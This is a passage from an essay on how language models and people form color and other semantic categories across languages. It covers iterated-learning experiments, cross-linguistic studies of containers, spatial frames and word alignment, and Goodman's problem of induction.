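In one of the starting lists, *Feglu* applies to an orange-red, a dark teal and a very pale blue. No ordinary color category includes all three but leaves out the colors between them, so any orderly categories that emerge can't have come from the examples.

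The four large models tested were Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. Within about four generations, the maps from all four came close to the theoretical limit of efficiency, which is the best trade-off between complexity and accuracy. They also became more similar to the maps of the survey's languages.

Efficiency alone is easy to achieve, since a map with one word for all 330 chips has no complexity and no accuracy, which puts it exactly on the theoretical limit. Staying near the limit with several useful categories is harder, and only Gemini did so across the whole range of complexity found in human languages and in the human chains. The other three models ended up with simpler maps, toward the lower end of that range. Rotating Gemini's final maps made them clearly less efficient and less like the survey's languages, while the results for the other models were less conclusive.

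Imel and Zaslavsky think the difference may come from how well the models learn from long lists of examples. When they added chains with fourteen words, which required 84 examples, most of the models immediately reverted to simple maps. Four smaller models did even worse, and in 19 of their 20 chains they gave every chip the same label by the end. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so Gemini's advantage may not hold among current ones.

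People also lose words when they pass on a language that nobody has to use. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026) reanalyzes an experiment by Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith, in which people learned invented words for 27 meanings from each other's answers. Within ten generations, the number of words had fallen from 27 to between two and five. In other chains, the experimenters removed examples that gave two meanings the same word, and about 16 words remained. Losing words is normal when people copy a language without needing to communicate, so the simple maps don't show that Gemma, Llama and Qwen learn differently from people. But people in the color experiment kept more complex maps under much the same conditions, and that difference still needs explaining.

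### What a chain reveals about its learners

Iterated learning is useful for studying induction because the examples never determine which category a new chip belongs to. Each learner has to guess, and some of its guesses become examples for the next learner. After enough generations, little remains of the starting labels, and the maps mostly reflect how the learners guess.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved a precise version of this. Their learners have a prior p(h), the probability they give to each naming system *h* before seeing any examples. On seeing examples *d*, they update it by Bayes' rule:

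p(h|d) ∝ p(d|h) × p(h)

Each learner then picks a system at random according to these updated probabilities and uses it to produce examples for the next learner. If one generation's systems follow the prior, so will the next generation's, because averaging the updated probabilities over all the examples that learners might see gives the prior again:

Σ p(h|d) × p(d) = p(h)

Under fairly general conditions, a chain eventually reaches the same distribution wherever it starts. Researchers can then estimate the learners' prior by counting how often each system appears late in the chains.

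The result depends on learners picking systems at random in proportion to their probability. Suppose one possible system has words for green and blue and the only other has words for dark and light. Every learner gives the green–blue system a prior probability of 80 percent and receives a single clue, which points to the previous learner's system 90 percent of the time. Learners who pick this way will switch from green–blue to dark–light 9.4 percent of the time and from dark–light to green–blue 37.4 percent of the time. In the long run, the share of learners with the green–blue system matches the prior, at 37.4 / (37.4 + 9.4), or 80 percent.

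By contrast, learners who always choose the more probable system follow a reliable clue every time, so the prior has no effect. When the clue is less reliable, they ignore it and always choose green–blue.

| Reliability of the clue | Long-run share with green–blue, learners who sample | Long-run share with green–blue, learners who choose the more probable system |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 80 percent | 50 percent |
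| 70 percent | 80 percent | 100 percent |

In the bottom row, a preference of 80 percent produces a universal pattern. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* likewise argues that cultural transmission can amplify weak biases in human languages, so a pattern found in all of them need not come from a strong bias.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied the method to language models. They assumed that a model learning from examples in its prompt behaves roughly like a Bayesian learner. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to 1, so that it would give each answer as often as the probability it assigned to that answer. In one test, they gave GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips, asked how many heads to expect in 100 more, and used its answer to generate the next ten flips.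 Repeating these steps formed a chain. The chains drifted toward coins that nearly always land heads or nearly always land tails, as human chains had.

GPT-4 may not really expect coins to be so biased. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, show that a model with no expectations about coins could produce the same result. If it always repeats the proportion of heads it has just seen, chance will eventually produce ten heads or ten tails, and the chain will stay there. A chain that starts with three heads out of ten will end at all heads 30 percent of the time and at all tails 70 percent of the time. Cui and Yu therefore vary the starting point, because a chain that reveals a prior should end up in the same place wherever it starts. GPT-4o mini failed this check with coins, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 passed. All the models passed when the question was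 about how long people live, so the same model can behave differently on different tasks.

The color chains with models only partly meet these conditions. Every learner in a chain is the same model, so the learners share a prior. But Imel and Zaslavsky started every chain from random labels, whereas Xu and colleagues started ten of theirs from stripes of hue or lightness to check that the starting point didn't matter. The appendix to the model study gives a temperature of 0.6 for every model except Gemini, so a model that gives two labels probabilities of 70 and 30 percent will choose them about 80 and 20 percent of the time. A slide from a December 2025 talk by Imel and Zaslavsky shows the model always taking the most probable label, which is even further from sampling labels in proportion to their probabilities. And a chain that reaches a map with a single word gets stuck there, so the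 collapse of the smaller models doesn't show that they expected one category.

The chains can be informative without meeting the proof's conditions. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites work in which learners that don't follow Bayes' rule showed similar dynamics, because they also learn and reproduce information imperfectly. Gemini's final maps show which naming systems survive repeated copying by Gemini, but not the probability Gemini assigned to each system at the start.

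### Did Gemini recognize the colors?

Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models are "not merely mimicking patterns in their training data" but have a humanlike bias toward efficient categories. The invented words rule out the simplest kind of mimicry, since no web page gives the range of *tovo*, but the models could still be using familiar categories under new names. Many web pages list sRGB values next to color words, and a model could recognize the numbers even if the prompt calls them "features". It might then sort the chips by their English names and use *tovo* for the reds and oranges. Because English is an efficient system, merging some of its neighboring categories could easily produce an efficient map that resembles one of the survey's languages.

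Several of the results are consistent with this explanation. In the English naming task, putting "rgb=" in front of the numbers could improve a model's answers, so labeling the numbers evidently helps. When Imel and Zaslavsky gave the four best models CIELAB coordinates instead, all four named the colors less well, as GPT-4 had in Marjieh and colleagues' experiment. CIELAB distances are closer than RGB distances to the differences people see, so a learner that only grouped similar numbers should form more humanlike categories with CIELAB.

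That comparison comes from the naming task, though, where a model has to connect the numbers to English words. A model unfamiliar with CIELAB would do badly there even if it had an excellent general bias. Invented words would remove this problem, but Imel and Zaslavsky ran the chains only with sRGB because the models had named CIELAB colors so poorly. An obvious next test would be to run them with CIELAB. Another would be to rotate the sRGB values in their three-dimensional space, which would keep all the distances between colors but make the numbers unrecognizable. If Gemini still produced the same categories from the rotated values, it could hardly be relying on color names it had learned from the web.

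Some of the structure could also come from the chips themselves. Gong, Gao and colleagues (2019) found in *Perceptual constraints on colours induce the universality of linguistic colour categorisation* that simulated learners without any experience of human language developed categories much like those in the World Color Survey when the colors they received reflected the constraints of human vision. The sRGB values also reflect human vision to some extent, as the pixels in photographs do.

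Imel and Zaslavsky respond to this by comparing the models with a very simple program, which gives each chip the label of the example with the closest sRGB values. In the chains with fourteen words, Gemini's maps were more efficient than the program's and more like human languages, so Gemini did more than match nearby numbers. The three other large models did worse than the program. But a model that recognized the colors would also beat a program that treats them only as numbers, so the comparison isn't evidence for a general bias over recognition. A version of the program that used CIELAB distances would show how much of Gemini's advantage comes from a better sense of which colors look alike.

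Gemini's maps were also more efficient than those from the human chains, and closer to the survey's languages. This is a little surprising if the chains measure a bias that Gemini shares with people. Gemini may make fewer careless mistakes over 330 questions. Or it may draw on what it has read about color, though the human participants knew they were looking at colors and could do the same. A control like the one with six English words, but with English categories merged to match the number of invented words, would help separate these explanations. Imel and Zaslavsky report no English control for the models' chains.

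### Circles with a spoke

A domain without familiar names would be a better test for a general bias. Imel and Zaslavsky tried Gemini on Shepard circles, which psychologists have used since the 1960s to study how people form categories. Each circle has one of eight sizes and a single spoke at one of eight angles, making 64 different circles. English has no common words for, say, large circles whose spokes point to the upper left, so Gemini couldn't rely on existing words as it might have with colors.

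At first they described each circle by two numbers, its radius and its angle, and Gemini did poorly. They suggest that Gemini could not have learned from the web what such pairs look like, whereas colors appear online in many forms. This explanation is reasonable, but it strengthens the objection to the color experiment. A general tendency to group similar items should have worked on unfamiliar pairs of numbers too. If Gemini can group numbers only when it has learned what they stand for, its success with sRGB probably depended on recognizing the values as colors.

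Gemini did much better when given pictures of the circles. In four sample chains with four invented words each, random labels gradually became compact categories that depended on both size and angle. This partly answers the objection, because it shows that Gemini can form orderly categories without a familiar set of names for them. But Imel and Zaslavsky tested only one model and didn't measure whether the categories were efficient. Even the simple program that copies the nearest label tends to produce connected regions.

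A preference for compact categories is enough to explain why an invented word covers neighboring colors rather than scattered ones such as an orange-red, a dark teal and a pale blue. But like Gärdenfors's convexity condition, it doesn't explain why the word's range would end at the boundary of *green* rather than at that of *xanh* or *wor*.

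## Other domains that languages divide differently

Color may be an unusually easy case for a text-trained model. Nearly everyone sees much the same color space, and web pages pair color words with exact numerical codes. Languages also differ in how they sort household objects and describe where things are, but writers supply no such codes for objects like jars or for positions like the far side of a tree.

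### Bottles, jars and armchairs

In a 1999 study by the psychologist Barbara Malt and her colleagues, speakers of American English, Argentine Spanish and Mandarin Chinese named 60 common containers and sorted them by similarity. The English speakers called most of them *bottle*, *jar* or *container*, while the Chinese speakers used a single word, *ping*, for the majority. The three groups agreed much more closely about similarity than about names.

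Containers therefore resemble colors, since people who name them differently can still agree about which ones are alike. Accidents of history may decide where the boundaries between names fall. For example, when a company names a new kind of juice package, people may keep using the name.

English separates seats for one person (chairs) from seats for several (sofas), while Mandarin separates hard seats (*yizi*) from soft, upholstered ones (*shafa*). An upholstered armchair therefore belongs with a wooden chair in English and with a sofa in Mandarin, so generalizing from one member of a named category to the others gives different results in the two languages.

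Suppose someone learns that a sofa catches fire easily and a wooden chair doesn't. The Mandarin grouping, which puts the armchair with the sofa, gives the better prediction about the armchair, because upholstery burns. If the sofa won't fit through a narrow door but the chair will, the English grouping of armchair with chair better predicts whether the armchair will fit. Neither grouping is the better natural kind in general, because which one predicts better depends on the property. Speakers of both languages can also see the upholstery and the width, so they don't have to rely on the name.

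### Left and right, north and south

Words for location can differ more deeply, because languages don't all use the same system of directions. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, describe three such systems, or frames of reference, that the linguist Stephen Levinson distinguished:

- A relative frame depends on a viewer. A ball is to the left of a car if it is on the left as the viewer sees it.
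- An intrinsic frame depends on the object. The ball is in front of the car if it is near the headlights, wherever the viewer stands.
- An absolute frame uses fixed bearings, such as north and south.

English speakers use fixed directions such as "north" to locate cities, but rarely to locate cups on a table. Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, use fixed directions even for small objects, with words for "uphill" and "downhill" that refer to the overall slope of their land.

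Levinson and his colleagues tested whether this habit goes beyond speech. A participant facing north might see a toy cow on the left of a row and a toy pig on the right. She then turns around to a second table and has to "make it the same". Keeping the cow on her left now puts it at the east end of the row, while keeping it at the west end puts it on her right. Dutch speakers mostly preserved left and right, and Tzeltal speakers mostly preserved the fixed directions.

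The choice resembles the one about the emeralds. Until the participant turns around, "the cow is on the left" and "the cow is at the west end" both fit everything she has seen. They describe different arrangements only after she turns. But unlike *grue*, both descriptions are well entrenched, each in a different community. Lee and colleagues quote Levinson's conclusion that languages differ in their "categorizations of 'same' and 'different' across spatial scenes".

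Peggy Li and Lila Gleitman replied in *Turning the tables* (2002) that the surroundings could explain the result, since the Dutch speakers had worked indoors and the Tzeltal speakers outdoors in a familiar landscape. They tested American students in a plain room, and most kept the toys in the same left-to-right order. With a conspicuous landmark beside the tables, many arranged the toys to match the landmark instead. Levinson and three colleagues answered that these students were using an intrinsic frame based on the landmark, not fixed bearings.

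The experiment has a weakness whichever side is right about the cause. "Make it the same" has two reasonable meanings, so participants may have been guessing which one the experimenter wanted, as in the similarity tasks that Pinker criticized. Their choices don't show that they would have trouble using the other description.

### Front and back in 109 languages

The relative frame itself varies between languages. A ball has no front, so a speaker who says something is "in front of the ball" has to assign one to the ball. Lee and colleagues describe three conventions for doing this.

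| Convention | Example language | Side of the ball nearest the viewer | Side of the ball to the viewer's right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected | English | front | right |
| Rotated | Tamil | front | left |
| Translated | Hausa | back | right |

Speakers of Hausa, a language of West Africa, usually describe a ball in front of them as if it faced the same way they do, so its front is the far side. Tamil speakers describe the ball as if it faced them, as another person would, so its left and right are the reverse of their own.

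Lee and colleagues tested nine models that receive images. In English, six clearly followed the reflected convention and three showed no clear preference. The researchers then tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in 109 languages, using machine-translated questions such as "Is the basketball in front of the car?" Each picture showed a basketball on one of four sides of an object, with a person nearby.

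For each convention, the researchers compared GPT-4o's probability of answering yes with an ideal value, which is 1 when the ball is exactly in the named direction, 0.5 when it is off to either side, and 0 when it is in the opposite direction. The error is the square root of the average squared difference.

The errors are easier to interpret alongside those of a hypothetical model that follows the English convention perfectly but answers every question with a firm yes or no. It would be right at the front and back but off by 0.5 at each side, so its error would be √[(0 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25) / 4], or 0.35. The Hausa convention reverses the English answers about front and back but not those about left and right, so the model's average error against it would be 0.57. The Tamil convention reverses left and right instead, so the average would again be 0.57.

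| Convention used as the standard | Imaginary model | GPT-4o in English | GPT-4o in Tamil | GPT-4o in Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected (English) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Rotated (Tamil) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Translated (Hausa) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

GPT-4o's errors are close to those of the imaginary speaker who follows the English convention in all three languages. If GPT-4o had followed the Hausa convention in Hausa, the lowest value in the last column would be in the bottom row. GPT-4o also preferred a relative frame in nearly all of the 109 languages. The exceptions included Konkani, Kurdish and Amharic, where its answers were almost random.

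English conventions therefore seem to dominate, but this test has limits. Hausa speakers can also use *front* as English speakers do, though less often. The objects in these pictures, such as cars and horses, have fronts of their own, so a plain ball would have tested the Hausa and Tamil conventions more cleanly. Lee and colleagues also left out absolute frames because these cause little ambiguity, so the experiment doesn't test the contrast between Dutch and Tzeltal.

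GPT-4o might also have failed because it couldn't use any other perspective. When the researchers asked it in English to answer from the viewpoint of the car or the person in the picture, it was right only about 51 percent of the time, and guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. This could help explain the Tamil result, since a model has to reverse left and right. It explains the Hausa result less well, because there the model only has to swap the words for front and back.

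GPT-4 had roughly learned the range of *xanh* in Vietnamese, but GPT-4o had not learned which positions the Hausa words for "in front of" and "behind" usually cover. Both results concern naming, so GPT-4o could represent the near and far sides of a car correctly and still use the wrong Hausa word for each.

### The company that words keep

Experiments with containers or toy animals cover a few languages and a few dozen objects at most. Researchers can compare far more words by using the text in which the words appear. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compares 1,010 meanings across 41 languages. It uses word vectors learned separately from each language's Wikipedia, so the vectors in one language could not influence those in another.

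The alignment of a word and its translation measures how closely their similarities to related words match. The calculation takes the 100 closest words to a word in its own language and compares their similarities to it with the similarities between their translations and the word's translation. For example, English *beautiful* has a similarity of 0.55 with *colourful* and 0.51 with *delicate*, while French *beau* has a similarity of only 0.22 with *multicolore* and 0.20 with *fin*. The alignment is the correlation between the two lists of similarities, averaged over both directions of translation.

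| Meaning | Average alignment |
|---|---|
| Numbers, units of time and close relatives | 0.49–0.84 |
| Food | 0.42 |
| Wind | 0.38 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
| Sad | 0.32 |
| Water | 0.28 |
| Move | 0.14 |
| Feather, branch | 0.12 |

For comparison, English words aligned with themselves at 0.53 on average when the vectors came from two different collections of English text. So 0.37 for *dog* is fairly high, and many number words align better across languages than a typical English word does with itself.

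Thompson and colleagues found no significant relationship between how concrete words are and how well they align across languages. Concrete words should align best if languages mostly label divisions that everyone can see. Li and Gleitman had described a strong version of this view, in which "humans invent words that label their concepts". Thompson and colleagues think the best-aligned words belong to tightly organized systems. Counting in tens is a human invention, but once a community adopts it, the relation between five and ten is fixed. Close relatives differ mainly by sex and generation, which also limits how much the words for them can vary.

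Irregular Danish number words align less well with other languages than the rest of the Danish numbers do. One example is *halvfjerds* (70), which comes from an old expression for three and a half twenties.

Words in two languages can have low alignment even when speakers agree about what they apply to. German and English speakers can recognize the same feathers, but *Feder* also means a metal spring, so it appears alongside different words than *feather* does. More generally, Thompson and colleagues found that words with several meanings align less well. Their measure compares what people write about things, so two words could have identical extensions and be equally entrenched but still align poorly.

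The same distinction applies to the study's strongest evidence against universal concepts, which is that languages align better when they are related or when their speakers have similar cultures or live closer together. These factors explain about 36 percent of the variation in alignment between pairs of languages. The link with culture is strongest for words about food and drink. This could mean that communities categorize food differently, or that they have the same categories but eat, farm and write about different things.

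Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, disagree with Thompson and colleagues about concreteness. They sorted words into ten groups by concreteness and found that the more concrete groups were more alike across 35 languages. They attribute the disagreement to method, since they compared all pairs in a sample of 10,000 words, near and distant, while Thompson and colleagues compared each word only with its closest neighbors. Concrete words might therefore relate more consistently to the vocabulary as a whole without having more consistent close neighbors.

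They mainly found that languages differ less in how words relate within a cluster of meanings than in how the clusters relate to each other. For example, words for heavenly bodies form similar clusters in many languages, but the distance between that cluster and the words for religion varies. The difference was small but very consistent. In one of their two collections of text, the correlation between languages was on average 0.058 higher within clusters than between them.

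For color, the relations within a cluster matter more, because someone who projects a property from one shade to another is usually choosing among neighboring shades. The result suggests that these neighbors are much the same for speakers of different languages. It provides little evidence about boundaries, since a word vector doesn't record where *green* stops.

The second collection consisted of English essays by 38,500 people taking a test of English as a foreign language. Their native languages showed in how they related words to one another, even in high-scoring essays, though less than in lower-scoring ones. Lewis and colleagues call this a semantic accent. It complicates the idea that a model trained on English text learns from a single community, because many people who write English online also think in other languages.

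### Eighty-one languages in two models

The word vectors in those studies came from a separate program for each language. In *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, Wang, Qin and Liu (2026) instead used two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, so their study is about how a single model relates words in different languages as well as about the languages themselves. Both models are several years old and much smaller than current ones.

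The researchers took 196 basic concepts, such as *eye*, *river* and *long*, in 81 languages. For each language, they used a model's vectors to rank all pairs of concepts from most to least similar. They measured the dissimilarity between two languages as 1 minus the correlation between their rankings, so identical rankings score 0 and unrelated ones score about 1. For example, with only three concepts, *leaf*, *tree* and *green*, one language might rank the pair *leaf* and *tree* first, *leaf* and *green* second, and *tree* and *green* third. If another language reverses the first two, the rank correlation is 0.5 and so is the dissimilarity.

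| Group | Examples | Number of concepts | Dissimilarity, mBERT | Dissimilarity, XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socio-Cultural | *long*, *green*, *four*, *cut* | 59 | 0.874 | 0.922 |
| Grammar & Function | *who*, *not*, *many* | 21 | 0.892 | 0.967 |
| Biological Core | *eye*, *mother*, *sleep* | 67 | 0.900 | 0.932 |
| Nature & Motion | *fish*, *leaf*, *river*, *swim* | 49 | 0.924 | 0.977 |
| All concepts | | 196 | 0.910 | 0.932 |

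In both models, relations among words for nature and motion differ more across languages than relations among sociocultural words do. This contrast remained when Wang and colleagues moved some concepts to other groups. They suggest that shared needs and well-organized systems such as numbers make sociocultural words more alike across languages, while local environments lead people to talk about nature differently.

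The group names make the finding sound more surprising than it is. The sociocultural group includes 19 verbs for physical actions, such as *cut*, *dig* and *pull*, along with adjectives such as *long* and *heavy*. The biological group includes words for mother and father. Thompson and colleagues had found that words for common actions align poorly, so the two studies agree less closely than their summaries suggest.

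Color is also in the sociocultural group, but it contributes only five of the 59 concepts: red, green, yellow, white and black. The study uses a standard word list that has no entry for blue, so it can't show whether *green* and *blue* relate to other words as *xanh* does. Its result for the whole group may not hold for color.

The overall agreement is very low. A dissimilarity of 0.910 corresponds to a correlation of 0.09, and 0.977 to one of about 0.02. The agreement was still higher than in all 2,000 tests in which the researchers shuffled the concepts, so it isn't due to chance. But speakers of Dutch and Danish surely relate rivers, fish and trees to each other more consistently than this, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the models.

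Wang and colleagues gave the models each word alone and used the last layer's vectors. Both choices probably lower agreement. The color words that Abdou and colleagues tested also matched human similarity better in sentences than alone. In Wang and colleagues' check of mBERT's layers, which used an earlier set of vectors, the dissimilarity for sociocultural words fell to 0.828 in the middle layers and was highest, at 0.874, in the last. This matches the evidence from sentences that languages are most alike in the middle of a model. The check didn't include words for nature and motion, so it doesn't show whether the contrast between the groups persists in the middle layers.

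Word frequency could also contribute to the contrast. In a separate analysis that accounted for English word frequency, mBERT showed almost no difference between the two groups. That analysis compared the vectors of individual words instead of the relations among them, so it doesn't prove that frequency caused the original contrast, but it is a reason to interpret the contrast cautiously.

In all four groups, languages with less similar word forms also had less similar relations among concepts. Wang and colleagues interpret this as an effect of language history, but shared spelling could produce the same result, as it could with color words. Their measure of relatedness can also be wrong. In one example, it places Icelandic closer to Marathi, an Indian language, than to Scots, although Icelandic and Scots are both Germanic. They use this example to show the effect of geography, because the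 vectors for Icelandic *green*, *four* and *five* are more like those of their Scots equivalents than their Marathi ones, but common ancestry and a shared alphabet explain that just as well.

### A seagull with a dog or with the sky

Communities can also differ in the kind of relation they use to group things. Given a seagull, the sky and a dog, Americans tend to pair the seagull with the dog, because both are animals. East Asians are more likely to pair it with the sky, where it flies. Both habits can guide induction. A disease found in seagulls is more likely to occur in dogs than in the sky, while soot found on seagulls is more likely to be in the air than on dogs.

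*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* used such triads to test GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, which is from the Chinese company Baidu. Each model answered the questions 100 times in Chinese and 100 times in English. A higher score means more pairs based on relationships instead of shared categories. The average score across both models was 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English, so the study reports no effect of language on this task.

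The averages hide two large shifts in opposite directions. The study gives ERNIE's score in each language, and GPT-4o's scores can be calculated from the combined averages.

| Model | Chinese prompts | English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 5.30 | 6.78 |
| GPT-4o | 8.90 | 7.30 |
| Average | 7.10 | 7.04 |

GPT-4o produced more relational pairs when prompted in Chinese, as people do, while ERNIE produced fewer. The prompt language affected both models, but not in a way predictable from the habits of Chinese speakers. If each model had simply learned how Chinese writers group things, both should have produced more relational pairs in Chinese.

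Other tasks in the same study gave equally uneven results. Chinese prompts made the models slightly more likely to explain a worker's lateness by the group or situation, as East Asian participants do. But the models mentioned more objects when describing a picture in response to English prompts (10.9 compared with 10.1), whereas in human studies Japanese participants mention more of the background. Longer English answers could explain this without any difference in attention.

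### Perception, convention and written evidence

These domains differ in what determines people's categories. Speakers of different languages perceive much the same similarities among colors and among containers, but many boundaries are possible, and each language sets its own by convention. Like the simple program that sorted six blues, a model could therefore use one set of similarities for all languages and a separate set of names for each.

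Number words are almost the opposite of color words. People can see that orange is close to red more easily than they can see that seventy is ten more than sixty, but languages that count in the same way have number words with the same extensions. *Five* and *cinco* share their entire record of projection, so a model has no conflict between them to resolve. Text is also full of dates, prices and lists that show how numbers are related.

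Spatial frames combine the difficulties. People everywhere can see which side of a tree is nearer to them, but perception doesn't determine whether to call that side the front or the back, and text seldom does either. A Hausa sentence that places a ball in front of a tree doesn't show where the ball is unless the writer adds a detail, such as that the tree hides it. By contrast, a model trained on text about *xanh* leaves and a *xanh* sky can infer the word's range from text about leaves and skies in other languages.

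This suggests that a model will follow a language's own categories where its training text contains evidence of them, and otherwise use the conventions of its dominant language. The spatial results fit this prediction, but they could also have a simpler explanation, that GPT-4o was trained on too little Hausa text. Testing the same model on Hausa color words would help to separate the two explanations. If it named colors as Hausa speakers do but still put the front of the ball on the wrong side, a shortage of Hausa text couldn't fully explain the spatial error.

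## Whose categories a multilingual model carries

A multilingual model learns from communities that draw the boundary of green in different places. GPT-4 used *xanh* almost as widely as Vietnamese speakers do, which suggests that it follows the community it is addressing. But GPT-4o described the front of a car in Hausa roughly as an English speaker would, and GPT-4 used *turquoise* for many colors that English, German and Arabic speakers call something else. Depending on which result one stresses, the model carries the categories of its dominant training language, of the language in the prompt, of no real community, or of all communities. Goodman's theory suggests that it may also carry no categories at all.

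### The speakers of the dominant language

English dominates the training data of many models. When the text in a smaller language leaves a distinction unclear, a model can use the English distinction instead, because it has seen far more examples of it. This would explain GPT-4o's answers in Hausa. It also fits the finding that Llama-2's middle layers were closest to English words when the model translated French into Chinese.

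Mylonas and colleagues concluded that Claude applies Western-centered standards to color in every language. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* cites similar findings that models' cultural values lean toward those of English-speaking Western countries, perhaps even in models built in China.

Even when asked in English, GPT-4 does not name colors as English speakers do. Its English naming map agreed with theirs clearly less than two groups of English speakers agreed with each other. So English can dominate a model's training text without giving the model the categories that English speakers use in conversation. The model's categories could be those of English web pages, but that is close to saying that they belong to no community of speakers.

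### The language of the prompt

A model that predicted Vietnamese text with English categories would often get the next word wrong, because Vietnamese writers use *xanh* for both leaves and the sky. A model that predicts both languages well has to learn both sets of categories and apply the one that fits the text. GPT-4's naming maps are what one would expect from such a model, and Niedermann and colleagues concluded from them that GPT-4 has color representations specific to each language.

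*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* calls the wider idea the substitutive paradigm because it involves treating a model prompted in Chinese as a substitute for Chinese participants. Evidence for this idea includes Lu and colleagues' (2025) finding that models gave more interdependent answers in Chinese.

Naming maps only weakly support this view, because a model asked in Russian should answer with Russian words however it processes the colors. On tasks that don't depend on particular words, the prompt language has had inconsistent effects. For example, ERNIE paired things by relationship less often when prompted in Chinese than in English, which is the opposite of the human pattern.

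The same study asked models how often they would ideally like to feel various emotions. Americans usually rate excited states higher than Chinese people do, and calm states lower. English prompts raised the models' ratings for both, from 4.12 to 4.52 for excited states and from 4.72 to 4.93 for calm states. If English prompts had shifted the models toward American preferences, the ratings for calm states should have fallen.

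### A community that doesn't exist

GPT-4's use of rare color names and its overuse of turquoise are hard to trace to any one community. A mixture of written sources could explain both. People who write about colors online are not a random sample of speakers, and someone describing a dress or a paint for sale needs a rare, precise word more than someone pointing at a color chip does.

*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* argues for the most general version of this answer, which it calls "machine culture". On this account, a model's tendencies come from the combined text of many communities and from later training to be helpful, and they match no human culture. A model's country of origin poorly predicted its answers. GPT-4o, from the United States, paired things by relationship more often than the Chinese model ERNIE did, again the reverse of the human pattern.

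ERNIE also gave calm emotions the maximum rating in all 100 of its English runs. No group of people answers that uniformly, so training ERNIE to be a cheerful assistant may have hidden whatever else it had learned. Such training probably affects answers about feelings more than answers about colors.

A model might even use categories that none of its sources have. Buckner's (2020) *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* raises this possibility for image classifiers. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, networks trained only on deliberately misleading images still classified ordinary photographs well. They had apparently learned from features that people can't recognize but that help predict what a picture shows. The innate sense of similarity that Quine describes would never pick out these features, yet a learner could generalize from them successfully. Buckner cautions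 that some of them may be artifacts of the method, comparable to lens flare in a photograph. Nobody has found such a feature in a text-trained model's treatment of color.

GPT-4's color vocabulary was nearly three times as large in Korean as in Vietnamese, which a single blend for all languages can't explain. A separate blend for each language, made up of the people who write it online, explains the difference better. Even then, the excess of turquoise may come from lists of web colors, which don't reflect how anyone speaks.

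### Every community

People see colors in much the same way, and all of them need color words that are few and informative. Text in every language should therefore carry some of the same structure, and a model trained on many languages could learn what they share. Huh and colleagues argue more generally that models trained on different kinds of data converge on one representation of the world that produced the data. The AI researcher John Wentworth's similar natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different learners will arrive at many of the same high-level categories, because the world makes some summaries more useful than others. Neither proposal is specifically about color.

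The best evidence for a shared core comes from experiments that move a concept between languages inside a model. In one, researchers inserted an average vector from other languages into EuroLLM, and it produced the French word for *mill*. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports a related result for two Llama models. In one test, researchers took the output of certain components during a French-to-English translation and inserted it during a German-to-Russian one. The study describes these components as language-agnostic, though the transfer worked better for some sets of languages than for others. In the paper's title, "induction" means continuing a pattern in the prompt, not induction in Goodman's sense.

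Berinmo speakers are the hardest case for this answer. Babies separate green from blue, but Berinmo adults found that division no easier to learn than an arbitrary split within green. If the boundary belonged to a core that all communities share, they should have learned it more easily. The core could instead include only similarities between colors, without boundaries, which most of the evidence supports. But those similarities don't determine what to expect of a yellowish green stone when *green* and *wor* lead to opposite predictions.

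Goodman would have had a different objection. *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Dorst, 2014) reconstructs it from a 1960 exchange. The philosophers Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein had argued that *green* differs from *grue* because a painter can represent green with a single pigment but needs two for grue. Goodman answered that a single picture could also represent grue, for instance with black and white cross-hatching. Ruling this out requires insisting on the usual ways of representing things, which is an appeal to custom, much like his own appeal to entrenchment. The same reply applies to convergence among models. They learn from sentences, photographs and color codes that people produced in customary ways, so their agreement is not independent of human habits.

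### No community

In Goodman's account, only predictions that somebody actually made count toward entrenchment. A text-trained model has been trained on many uses of the word *green* but has never examined an emerald. On a strict reading, it has acquired people's words, and the similarities among the things they describe, but has no record of projections of its own. Its prediction about the next emerald would then be only a prediction of what people are likely to write.

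This argument would also count against children. A six-year-old has made very few predictions about minerals, yet Goodman's theory still favors *green* over *grue* for her because it relies on her community's record of predictions. One could object that the child belongs to the community and will add to its record, while the model is only trained on it. That objection would depend on what makes someone a member of the community, and Goodman gave no test for this.

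It also doesn't follow that a model can't project just because it was trained to predict words. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy, which mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system can do. Experiments can show whether a model extends new properties in an orderly way, and their results are the main difficulty for anyone who thinks it has no categories to project.

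### How models extend new properties

Psychologists call this kind of inference property induction. They tell someone that robins have a certain kind of bone, for example, and ask whether sparrows have it too. In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) gave pairs of such arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles to 110 people and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and asked which in each pair was stronger. The table shows three of the eleven patterns they tested, with typical examples.

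| What differs | Stronger argument in theory | Weaker argument in theory | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Robins and blue jays have it, so sparrows do | Robins and blue jays have it, so geese do | Agreed | Agreed |
| Typicality | Robins have it, so all birds do | Penguins have it, so all birds do | Agreed | Agreed |
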